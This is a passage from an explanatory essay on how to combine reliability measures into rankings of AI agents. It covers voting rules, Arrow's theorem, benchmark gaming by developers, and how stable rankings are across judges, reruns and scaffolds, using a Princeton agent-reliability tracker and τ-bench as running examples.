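For most reliability rankings, the best compromise is to set pass marks on the properties where weakness is unacceptable, then rank the systems that pass by a weighted mean. The pass marks prevent high scores elsewhere from offsetting an unacceptable weakness, and the mean uses the rest of the data. This rule can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because each system passes or fails on its own scores. If the pass marks and scales are fixed, adding a system can't reverse the order of two already in the table.

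Suppose a company wants an agent to handle bookings without supervision, and requires at least 0.95 for safety and 0.75 for both consistency and predictability. The tracker's first five agents pass and keep their published order. GPT-5.5 fails because its consistency is 0.72, although its predictability is the second highest in the table. A company whose staff approve every booking might set the minimum for consistency at 0.70, and GPT-5.5 would then return to sixth place.

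Which agents pass still depends on the limits. If the first company raised its consistency limit to 0.78, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the fifth-ranked agent would each fail by 0.01, leaving only the first, second and fourth. A list of the failed agents, with the limit each one missed and by how much, would show a buyer how close those two came. The tester can also run more trials on any agent near a limit before deciding.

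When the possible harm is severe, an agent should pass only if tests show that it meets the limit. A company can require the whole margin of error to lie on the safe side of the limit, so that an agent fails if there are too few tests to settle the question. With only 130 attempts, even an agent with a perfect record could not meet a limit of one serious breach in a thousand. The company would then have to pay for more testing, restrict what the agent can do or keep a person in charge of the final step.

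## Ranking by votes among the measures, and what Arrow's theorem rules out

Taking any kind of mean requires deciding how much a gain on one measure offsets a loss on another, and most buyers would struggle to say how much calibration they would give up for a little more robustness. Voting appears to avoid this decision. The tester treats each measure as a voter, ranking the systems from best to worst by that measure, then combines the rankings with a voting rule. Only the order of the systems matters, so a calibration error, an attack success rate and a letter grade can all be used without a common scale.

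Voting ignores how far apart the systems score on each measure, and it handles some patterns of disagreement among the measures badly. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule based only on rankings can meet a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restated the theorem for benchmarks, with test tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. The theorem also applies when the voters are reliability measures.

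### Four voting rules

- Pairwise majority: A beats B if more measures rank A above B than rank B above A.
- Borda count: on each measure, a system gets one point for every rival it beats, and the tester adds up the points.
- Mean win rate: a system's Borda points divided by the number of comparisons it took part in.
- Kemeny ranking: the order that reverses the fewest pairs, counted over all the measures' rankings.

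When there are no ties, the Borda count, mean win rate and average percentile always produce the same order. Averaging percentiles, one of the five ways of rescaling described earlier, is therefore a voting rule. Gordienko and colleagues, in *Beyond Arrow*, note that MTEB, a leaderboard of text-embedding models, uses the Borda count.

The Kemeny ranking uses the same count of reversed pairs as Kendall's tau. For each possible final order, the tester calculates

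total distance = sum over measures of (pairs that the measure and the final order put in opposite orders)

and picks the order with the smallest total. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) calls this perhaps the most prominent method of combining rankings. Several orders can share the smallest total, and the paper then chooses between them by a fixed convention.

### A cycle at the top of the tracker

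Princeton University's tracker shows what can go wrong. Below, Agent 1 and Agent 2 are ranked first and second, and the brackets show the order of the top three under each group of measures.

| Agent | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.82 (2nd) | 0.84 (1st) | 0.94 (3rd) |
| Agent 2 | 0.84 (1st) | 0.80 (3rd) | 0.95 (2nd) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.77 (3rd) | 0.81 (2nd) | 0.97 (1st) |

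Agent 1 beats Gemini on consistency and predictability. Gemini beats Agent 2 on predictability and robustness. Agent 2 beats Agent 1 on consistency and robustness. Each comparison is decided by two votes to one, so no ranking agrees with all three results. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. Near-ties also produced a cycle under the earlier safety-first rule, but majority voting has no tolerance for the tester to adjust.

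The other rules don't pick a single order. Each agent comes first once, second once and third once, so each gets three Borda points. The orders given by consistency, predictability and robustness tie for the smallest Kemeny distance, each reversing four of the nine comparisons. The published order (Agent 1, Agent 2, Gemini) reverses five.

Gemini leads Agent 2 on predictability by only 0.01, and Agent 2 leads Agent 1 on robustness by the same amount. The cycle depends on both leads. If further testing reversed the predictability gap, Agent 2 would beat both of the others. If it reversed the robustness gap instead, Agent 1 would beat both. Voting by measure counts a lead of 0.01 as much as a lead of 0.07, so noise can decide which system comes first.

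The cycle also depends on measuring predictability with the Brier score. With calibration or AUROC instead, Agent 2 beats both Agent 1 and Gemini. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) advises testers to check for faulty metrics before concluding that a disagreement between voting rules reflects a real conflict. Here that check doesn't remove the problem, because another cycle holds under all three predictability metrics: Agent 1 beats GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 beats Agent 2, and Agent 2 beats Agent 1.

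Adding the other 12 agents breaks the ties, but each rule then gives a different order. When two agents have the same printed score, each gets half a point in the Borda count.

| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published mean | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Fourth-ranked agent |
| Borda count | Gemini 3.5 Flash (35.5) | Agents 1 and 2 tied (34.5) | | Fourth-ranked agent (30) |
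| Kemeny ranking | Agent 1 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Agent 2 |

Gemini's Borda lead depends on agents that hardly anyone would buy. The fourteenth-ranked agent, which gets 28% of its tasks right, scores below Gemini on all three groups but above Agent 1 on robustness, by 0.95 to 0.94. If that agent is removed from the table, Gemini and Agent 1 tie for first. If the fifth-ranked agent is also removed, Agent 1 leads by half a point.

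### Arrow's theorem

Arrow showed that better rules can't remove all of these problems at once. Suppose a tester has at least three systems and at least two measures, and uses only the rankings that the measures produce. No rule can then meet all five of these conditions:

- Every pattern: the rule gives an answer for any possible combination of rankings.
- Consistent ranking: the answer ranks every pair, with ties allowed, and contains no cycles.
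- Unanimity (also called the weak Pareto condition): if every measure ranks A above B, so does the final ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the final order of A and B depends only on how each measure orders A and B, and not on where any other system stands.
- No dictator: no single measure decides every pair on which it has a strict preference, regardless of the others.

The table shows which condition each rule gives up.

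| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Consistent ranking, because of cycles |
| Borda count, mean win rate, Kemeny ranking | Independence |
| Safety first, with other measures only as tie-breakers | No dictator |
| Dominance | Consistent ranking, because some pairs stay unranked |
| Mean of scores | The restriction to rankings |

The last row matters most in practice, since most leaderboards average scores.

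### Why one measure ends up deciding everything

The tracker's top three form the pattern used in one standard proof of Arrow's theorem. A group of measures is decisive if the final ranking puts A above B whenever every measure in the group does, however the other measures rank them. By unanimity, all the measures together are decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group of two or more measures contains a smaller decisive group.

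Suppose predictability and robustness are decisive together. Both rank Gemini above Agent 2, so the final ranking must do the same. It also has to place Agent 1, and there are two possibilities:

- Agent 1 finishes above Agent 2. Only predictability ranks them that way, so it has overruled consistency and robustness.
- Agent 1 doesn't finish above Agent 2. Gemini is above Agent 2, so Gemini must also be above Agent 1. Only robustness ranks them that way, so it has overruled consistency and predictability.

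In either case, the combined order follows one measure on a pair of systems that all the other measures rank the opposite way. By independence, it must also follow that measure on that pair in every other table where the measures split in the same way on the pair.

The next step extends this power to other pairs. Suppose predictability alone can put X above Y when every other measure ranks Y above X. Suppose also that predictability ranks X first, Y second and a third system, Z, last, while every other measure ranks Y above both X and Z. The final ranking puts X above Y because predictability decides that pair, and Y above Z because all the measures agree. It must therefore put X above Z. The other measures could order X and Z either way, so predictability decides that pair too.

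Similar tables extend predictability's power to every pair of systems, which makes it a dictator. With more measures, the tester splits a decisive group of measures in two and repeats the argument until one measure is left. The theorem requires the rule to give an answer for every pattern of rankings because each step depends on the rule's answer for a particular table.

### What the theorem leaves open

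If one system leads on every measure, any sensible rule puts it first, so Arrow's theorem doesn't show that every ranking is arbitrary or that every set of test results causes trouble. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* compared four models and found no cycles. One model was a clear winner, and the Borda count and two other rules gave the same order on the three metrics that passed the paper's checks. This was an easy case, though, because the table was small and one system dominated.

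Arrow's theorem is about rules that must work for any pattern of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues think this requirement is unreasonable for benchmarks, because metrics are related in systematic ways and many patterns never occur. Hedden and Nebel defend it in the general case, arguing that people often don't know in advance which patterns are possible. Both points seem right, but for different testers. Testers who set the rule before seeing the results, as those running a public leaderboard should, can't be sure that a cycle won't appear next year, while a tester choosing from one finished table can check for one.

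Arrow's independence condition requires the order of two systems to depend only on how they rank against each other on each measure, so even a plain mean breaks it. A weaker version lets the rule use the two systems' scores, but not those of other systems, and a mean on fixed scales meets it. The weaker version is enough for most buyers, who want the order of two systems to stay the same when a third is added and have no reason to object to a rule that takes the size of a gap into account.

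### Scores that can be compared

Using scores instead of ranks doesn't by itself avoid Arrow's theorem, as the economist Amartya Sen explained in 1970. Suppose the measures are interval scales with unrelated units. Changing a measure's unit and zero can turn any two different scores into any other two in the same order, so 0.82 and 0.84 could just as well be 0.10 and 0.90. A rule that compares two systems without using the other systems' scores can then use only which of the two scores higher on each measure, so the theorem still applies.

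The way to avoid Arrow's result is to make gaps on one measure comparable with gaps on another. In *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* (2004), Christian List extended the frameworks of Arrow and Sen to people whose welfare has several dimensions. He found that one dimension dominates when the dimensions are not comparable enough, and that a range of rules becomes possible when they are. To rank AI agents this way, somebody has to set an exchange rate between the measures, which voting was supposed to make unnecessary.

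Philosophers of science have argued about the same choice. The historian Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by several criteria, such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that no single procedure for weighing them is the right one. Okasha (2011), in *Theory choice and social choice*, treated the criteria as voters and the theories as candidates. If Arrow's conditions hold for theory choice, no acceptable procedure exists, which is a worse problem than the one Kuhn described.

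Okasha proposed avoiding Arrow's result as Sen had, by giving the procedure more information than rankings. He connected this approach with Bayesian reasoning and statistical model selection. Some model selection methods, for example, score a model by how well it fits the data and subtract a penalty for each extra parameter. The penalty explicitly sets how much the fit must improve to justify another parameter.

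Michael Morreau's objection to Okasha's argument, as Hedden and Nebel describe it, is that a theory's simplicity never changes, so simplicity can rank a given set of theories in only one way and many patterns of rankings are impossible. This objection is weaker for AI systems, since nobody can know before testing which of two agents will be more consistent. Jacob Stegenga doubted that Sen's remedy suits the choice between theories. Okasha later replied to both critics.

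*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes another way to avoid Arrow's result, using one set of verdicts for all the criteria. Boyer Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, continues the debate using grades instead of rankings. A tester could likewise grade consistency and robustness from poor to excellent. The grades would help only if "good" meant the same level of quality on both measures. Deciding that again requires a judgement about how the measures compare.

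### When the measures have different kinds of scale

The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved a result that looks even worse for mixed reliability profiles. It applies when the measures fall into two or more groups, each with an ordinal, interval or ratio scale, and scores in one group can't be compared with scores in another. For example, one group might be letter grades for abstention and another might be calibration errors.

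Hedden and Nebel state the theorem in a form close to Arrow's. The rule must produce a consistent ranking from any table of scores, compare two systems using only their own scores, and put A above B if A is better on every measure. Tiny changes in scores must not change its results abruptly. It must also give the same ranking after any change of scale allowed for the groups of measures, such as a different unit for one group. Khmelnitskaya showed that under these conditions one group determines the whole ranking, and the others don't count even as tie-breakers. A ranking of agents by grades and calibration errors would have to ignore one or the other.

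Dropping the ban on abrupt changes allows lexicographic rules, which Hedden and Nebel think are too extreme for many concepts. They also consider giving up complete rankings or making the groups comparable, but prefer to reject the requirement about changes of scale.

Hedden and Nebel argue that this requirement confuses two kinds of change. If all the numbers for an object's length, width and height double, someone may have switched from inches to half inches, or the object may really have become twice as large. The usual mathematics includes only the numbers, so it treats both cases alike. A ranking shouldn't depend on the choice of units, but it may well depend on a real change in the things it ranks. Hedden and Nebel therefore replace bare numbers with quantities that carry their units, such as 5 kg instead of 5. A rule can then specify how much of one quantity is worth how much of another,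 and the theorem no longer excludes it.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that weighing different kinds of measure is impossible. It doesn't show which weights are right, and Hedden and Nebel don't recommend a particular rule. They expect different concepts to need different methods.

The theorem doesn't apply to most reliability measures, because they are on absolute scales, as proportions are. It also requires that scores can take any value, including negative ones. If every score is positive and on a ratio scale, a weighted geometric mean meets all of Khmelnitskaya's conditions.

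### Patterns that keep majority voting consistent

Another option is to keep pairwise majority voting and hope that no cycles occur. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that they can't if the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters, here the measures, is odd. Rankings are single-peaked if the tester can arrange the systems along one line so that each measure's ranking peaks at one system and falls with distance from it on either side. If models are arranged by size, for example, speed might peak at the smallest model and accuracy at one of the larger ones. The system at the middle peak then beats every other system in a majority vote.

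This means that among any three systems, the one in the middle of the line never comes last. The tracker's top three fail this test because each comes last on one group: Gemini on consistency, Agent 2 on predictability and Agent 1 on robustness.

Gordienko and colleagues checked how often real benchmarks have such structure, mainly using HELM, a Stanford University framework for testing language models. They used results for about 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and treated the metrics as voters within each subject. On formal logic, for instance, they found this cycle:

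| Metric | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

Majority voting among the metrics produced at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. A subject counted if any three of the six metrics produced a cycle among any three models, and each subject had roughly 30,000 such combinations. With so many chances for a cycle to appear, the result doesn't show that a typical comparison contains one.

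Gordienko and colleagues' other experiments give a better idea of how common the problem is. They paired each of 83 sets of three to nine models with each of 42 sets of three to six metrics, giving 3,486 settings. In 1,426 settings (41%), the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. Across all pairs of setting and subject, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings of the same sizes.

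The choice of metrics made a large difference. This table covers the sets of three metrics, and the percentages are shares of individual cases.

| Metrics used as voters | Single-peaked | Majority gives a consistent ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82% | 99.9% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 40% | 81% |

The accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one, so they are expected to agree. When two of three measures are nearly identical, they nearly always outvote the third. Majority voting then gives consistent results because it mostly ignores one of the measures, which someone building a reliability profile would not want. Consistency also fell with more models. With three metrics, majority voting was consistent in 98% of cases with three models but only 80% with nine.

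The HELM tests used mostly accuracy and efficiency metrics, and none used calibration or robustness, so the results can't show how often reliability measures would be single-peaked. The closest evidence is a small test in the appendix, which compared six traditional classifiers on 63 datasets by accuracy, robustness to altered inputs and robustness to altered labels. The rankings were single-peaked on only seven datasets, but majority voting gave a consistent order on 51 and a classifier that beat all the others on 60. Single-peaked rankings guarantee a consistent order, but majority voting can also produce one without them.

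### Choosing a shortlist instead of an order

When majority voting produces a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one system still beats every other. If none does, they recommend reporting the smallest group whose members each beat every system outside it, which voting theorists call the Smith set. In their test of seven classifiers on accuracy, training time and prediction time, 40 of 80 datasets had a consistent ranking and another 21 had an overall winner. For 18 of the remaining 19, the Smith set excluded at least one classifier.

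On the tracker's three groups, the Smith set contains Agent 1, Agent 2, Gemini and GPT-5.5, each of which beats all 11 agents outside it. No other agent dominates any of these four or the seventh-ranked agent, which has the best robustness score. The seventh-ranked agent is outside the Smith set because it loses to all four on the other two groups. A buyer can choose among the four according to their own priorities.

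A shortlist, like dominance, doesn't give a complete ranking, so it doesn't suit anyone who must publish a full list. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) observes that benchmark designers usually aim for a total order despite Arrow's theorem. A shortlist is still enough for most buyers, who want to know which systems deserve a closer look.

### Rankings that depend on who else is in the table

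Borda count and mean win rate avoid cycles by giving up independence. Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models on a world history test by their average rank on accuracy, time and output length. Claude 3 Opus was third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They then added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15, faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude fell to fifth. Adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair in this way on 44 of the 57 subjects.

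A developer could exploit this. Suppose a leaderboard ranks only the tracker's top three by Borda count, which leaves them tied. If Google entered a second version of Gemini that scored 0.005 lower on every group, Gemini would beat the new version on all three groups, Agent 1 would beat it on two, and Agent 2 would beat it on one. The totals would become 6, 5 and 4, and Gemini would win without any improvement. The developers of Agents 1 and 2 could use the same trick. It would not work if the leaderboard ranked by a mean on fixed scales.

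Zhang and Hardt measured this kind of instability on 18 multi-task benchmarks. For benchmarks that rank by win rate, they looked for the models whose addition would most disturb the order of the existing ones. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This brings the task's scores closer together without changing their expected order, so the task has less influence on the mean.

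They compared this sensitivity with diversity, which is 0 if all the tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to these changes. No benchmark balanced the two better than a straight line between two useless extremes, a benchmark that repeats a single task and one that ranks models at random.

The researchers' sensitivity figures describe the worst changes they could find, so ordinary updates will usually do less damage. It is also debatable whether adding random answers is an irrelevant change. It is irrelevant to someone who cares only about the order of the systems on each task, but a company that has decided how much each wrong refund costs has good reason to use the size of the gaps between them.

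The general trade-off between diversity and stability is still a problem for reliability rankings, which combine diverse measures by design. The tracker's three groups have a diversity of about 0.43 by Zhang and Hardt's formula, compared with about 0.67 for three unrelated measures. A tester could make the order more stable by dropping the groups that disagree, but would then lose the information that made separate measures worth collecting.

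### How easily developers can game each rule

Voting rules also differ in how much a developer gains by training a model on the test. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks each model's developer would have to train on to reach first place. They assumed that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on it and changes nothing else, which favors a developer who cheats. The table shows the median number of tasks for 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

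| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean is easy to game because a perfect score on a hard task, where everyone else does badly, adds a large margin that can make up for weak results elsewhere. Mean win rate ignores margins, so a model can gain no more from a task than a win over every rival. Pairwise majority can resist gaming only up to a point, because a model that comes first on half of the tasks can't lose a majority vote to any rival. The typical developer needed to come first on exactly half of the tasks.

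Gordienko and colleagues also proved that under the Borda count, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This is weak protection, since they computed the exact answers for both benchmarks with standard software.

The medians describe a typical model, but a developer whose model is already near the top has more reason to cheat. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer would lift about 44 models past the leader under the mean, 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. On MMLU, it would lift two models past the leader under the mean and none under the other two methods.

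Ranking by votes resists this kind of cheating, but a model's rank can depend on which other models are compared. HELM first used mean win rate because its metrics had different scales. In 2025 its new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, switched to mean scores because win rates depend on which models are in the table and can change a lot when scores change a little.

These results come from benchmarks with dozens of tasks, but a reliability ranking may have only three or four groups of measures. With three groups, an agent that comes first on two wins a majority vote, and some measures are easy to improve without helping users. If Gemini raised its predictability score to 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence after every task, it would stay third under the tracker's mean, but under pairwise majority it would tie with Agent 1 and beat the other 13 agents in the table.

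## Testing whether the order survives new benchmarks and reruns

Every rule for combining measures uses scores that would differ slightly if the tests were rerun. Suppose agent A ranks above agent B in March but below it in June, although nobody has changed the weights on the measures or added an agent. Random noise may have reversed two nearly equal scores. The tester may have changed the procedure, for example by using a different judge. Or the June benchmark may measure something that B does better.

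If two systems swap places because of noise, the tester can collect more data or call the pair a tie. If they swap because of the test procedure, the tester can fix the procedure or average over several versions of it. A real difference between benchmarks is useful information, and averaging would hide it from a buyer who cares about only one of them.

| Possible cause | What to repeat | What to report |
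|---|---|---|
| Noise | the same test, and random samples of its tasks | an interval for each rank |
| Changed procedure | the same tasks with other judges, raters or software | how much of the variation each choice explains |
| Different benchmarks | the same systems on both | Kendall's tau with an interval, and the pairs that clearly reverse |

### Bootstrap intervals on ranks

The bootstrap estimates noise by treating a test's tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks it might have included. The tester draws 26 tasks at random, with replacement, from the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then recomputes every score, ranks the agents, and repeats this several thousand times. If an agent finishes between second and fifth in 95% of the draws, its 95% rank interval is second to fifth. Each draw has to use the same tasks for every agent,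 because hard tasks tend to lower everyone's score and comparing agents on different draws would exaggerate the noise.

The Princeton team's five attempts at each task show how much an agent's results vary on the same task, but not how much they would vary on other tasks. If an agent has 80% accuracy on the 26 tasks and all 130 attempts are independent, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.16/130), or 3.5 percentage points. If it solves the same tasks every time, the standard error is √(0.16/26), or 7.8 points, and more reruns would not reduce it.

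### Judges that change their verdicts

Many benchmarks use a language model to judge answers. Testers usually try to make the judge repeatable by pinning it to one version and turning off random sampling. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested how well this works with Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models as judges. On two of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judges compared answers from ten models with those of a fixed baseline model. Ayyagari ran each judge ten times on the same answers, so any change in a verdict came from the judge.

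On Arena-Hard, two runs of Gemini gave different verdicts on 4.9% of comparisons on average. Its verdict changed across runs on only 12.5% of the comparisons, and on those, two runs differed about 40% of the time.

Averaging over hundreds of prompts removed most of the effect. Under all four judges, no model switched between beating the baseline and losing to it, and the same model came first in every run. The baseline result is a lenient test because a model only has to stay on the same side of 50%. The order of models with similar win rates was less stable. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B won 39.6% and 39.3% of their AlpacaEval comparisons, and their order reversed in four of the ten runs judged by Gemini. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

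Ayyagari then used a bootstrap to check the nine pairs of neighbouring models in each ranking. A pair counted as unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the samples. The table shows the number of unresolved pairs with Gemini as judge.

| What varied in the bootstrap | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Judge's runs only | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
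| Both | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Even with a perfectly consistent judge, the order of just as many neighbouring systems would have remained unresolved. A tester in this position should therefore add prompts before adding reruns.

Replacing the judge changed the order more than rerunning it did. On Arena-Hard, two runs of the same judge had an average Kendall's tau of at least 0.90, but tau between Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 0.42, so they put about 13 of the 45 pairs in opposite orders. On AlpacaEval, the judges agreed much more closely, with tau between 0.87 and 0.96. A length limit that cut off some answers may explain part of the disagreement on Arena-Hard, since judges may differ in how they score an unfinished answer.

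Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings one would expect in advance, such as a developer's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in every Gemini run, but only eight held in every run of every judge. One disputed pair was Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. Gemini ranked its own answers higher, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen's higher. Favouritism or the unfinished answers could explain this.

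These judges are no longer the newest models, but the same check would suit the Princeton tracker, which relies on a language model to score safety from transcripts. Running a second judge on the same transcripts would show whether a 0.01 difference in safety between two agents is real.

### Experts and crowd workers

A ranking can stay the same when different people judge the answers, even if they disagree on individual comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. In 2,885 comparisons, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. Both groups' labels still put the six models in the same order. In a second dataset, a benchmark's authors and outside experts disagreed on the winner in 8.5% of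 cases but also ranked six models identically.

Jha warns against taking much comfort from this. Switching from experts to crowd workers moved each model's win rate by a typical 1.9 percentage points, so the gap between two models changed by about 2.6. If these changes follow a bell curve, the chance that two models swap places is

1 − Φ(gap / 2.6)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Two models 4.3 points apart have a 5% chance of swapping. The closest pair in Jha's ranking was only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance, so the identical orders were partly luck.

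A longer list of models covering the same range of win rates has smaller gaps. The last two columns below show the results of Jha's formula for every pair of models, assuming equal spacing.

| Models in the list | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model moves | Expected reversed pairs | Expected tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% | 0.3 of 15 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% | 2 of 45 | 0.90 |
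| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% | 13 of 190 | about 0.86 |

The third column makes the problem look worse than it is. A list of twenty models is almost certain to change somewhere, but about 93% of its pairs of models would keep their order. Real leaderboards often have clusters of nearly equal models, and these would swap places more often than equal spacing suggests.

Errors can't cancel out, however, when a developer uses each label separately, for example to check an automated judge. Three language models that Jha tested as judges agreed with the crowd workers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. A judge's measured agreement with humans therefore depends partly on whether the tester hired crowd workers or experts.

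### Why more tasks don't always help

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, keeps track of its work and turns its output into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the order on agent leaderboards comes from the models and how much from the scaffolds. Their main data are 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They count one model at two reasoning settings as two models.

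They use generalisability theory, a method from educational testing that splits the variation in scores into components. On each benchmark, some variation comes from models that do better across the board, some from tasks that are harder, and some from scaffolds that work better. The rest comes from interactions, as when one model suits a particular scaffold. The tester can then estimate how far a ranking would hold up under new conditions:

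ranking reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. MT is the variance from some models suiting particular tasks, MS is the variance from some models suiting particular scaffolds, and R is all other variance, including chance. The test uses t tasks and s scaffolds. The result ranges from 0, when the order is all noise, to 1. A task that is equally hard for every model doesn't enter the formula, because it doesn't change the order.

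Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by t, so MS/s stays the same. The table shows what this means for a budget, using invented values of 1 for M and MS, 2 for MT and 3.3 for R.

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Attempts per model | Ranking reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 0.77 |

Ten times as many tasks barely help, while spreading the original 100 attempts over four scaffolds helps a lot.

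The real benchmarks show the same pattern. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the reliability of model rankings ranges from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.10 on any benchmark. Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, already has 300 tasks, and adding more would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

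Rankings of complete systems (a model plus its scaffold) are much more dependable, with estimates of 0.94 to 0.99. A good match between model and scaffold counts as signal for someone buying a finished agent, because it is part of the product. The same leaderboard is a much less reliable guide for a company that plans to put the model into its own scaffold.

Hardy and colleagues also estimate how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. The estimate is 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web. These estimates are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58.

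A table with high ranking reliability (M) can still have neighbouring models in the wrong order, because M depends on which models are included. An M of 0.95 means that the real differences between models have 19 times the variance of the noise. If a buyer drops the weak models and the real differences among the rest have a tenth of the original variance, the ratio falls to 1.9 and M to 0.66. Hardy and colleagues therefore recommend estimating M again whenever the set of models changes.

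More benchmarks also help when ranking models for varied work. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.44 from one benchmark and 0.75 from nine with the same total number of tasks. About 14 tasks from each of the nine would give 0.71 for roughly $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for running everything. This argument doesn't apply to an airline that needs only a booking agent, since good results on scientific programming would not make up for bad ones on refunds.

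### Correcting the airline benchmark

The Princeton team's correction of τ-bench lets us test directly what happens when a benchmark changes. Princeton's *Benchmark* pages list the same 13 agents for the original 50 airline tasks and for the 26 tasks without known errors. Both tables use an older formula for outcome consistency, so their scores can be compared with each other but not with those on the current tracker.

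Removing the faulty tasks raised the top agent's accuracy from 58.4% to 83.1% and its predictability from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues explain that a wrong answer key makes an agent that solved the task look overconfident.

The overall order hardly changed. Matching the agents by their detailed scores gives these counts, based on the printed two-decimal figures:

| Score | Pairs of agents that change places, out of 78 |
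|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 3 |
| Accuracy | 3 |
| Predictability | 3 |
| Consistency | 8 |
| Robustness | 25 |

For overall reliability, tau is 0.92, and all three pairs that switched order were nearly tied. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* pages for the original and corrected tasks show GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting moving from fifth to fourth. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from eleventh to last, but its score of 0.68 on Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page is only 0.02 below that of the agent in eleventh place. Some of the agreement is automatic because the 26 tasks are also part of the 50.

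Robustness gave a very different result. Nearly a third of the pairs of agents switched order between the two tests, even though the tests share half their tasks. All the agents except Claude 3.5 Haiku scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on both versions, so small changes were enough to reorder them. Robustness scores would therefore be a poor basis for choosing between two agents near the top. The reversals have little effect on the overall order because the agents differ much more on predictability.

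### GAIA and τ-bench

Agreement between different benchmarks is weaker. GPT-5.5 ranks second of 15 on the corrected airline tasks, but the row with its scores is eighth on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. At least six of its 14 comparisons with other agents therefore reverse. The drop in its consistency on GAIA seems too large to be noise.

Princeton's *Key Findings* page describes reliability profiles as highly dependent on the type of task, and advises against relying on a single benchmark. The advice is good, but the results don't prove that the tasks caused the differences between profiles, because Rabanser and colleagues used a different scaffold for each benchmark. The airline agents called tools directly, while the GAIA agents worked in a loop that alternates between reasoning and actions such as browsing or running code. The researchers acknowledge that other scaffolds might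 produce quite different profiles. To separate the effect of the task from that of the scaffold, a tester would have to run the same agents on both benchmarks with at least two scaffolds that work on both.

For some properties, the agents' order can't meaningfully reverse between benchmarks because one benchmark barely tests the property. All 15 agents score 0.99 or 1.00 for safety on GAIA, where most tasks involve finding answers and agents have few chances to break a rule. On the corrected airline tasks, where agents can issue wrong refunds, the 13 agents in the older table score from 0.81 to 1.00 for safety. Averaging the two scores cuts the differences between agents on the airline tasks in half.

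### How closely other benchmarks agree

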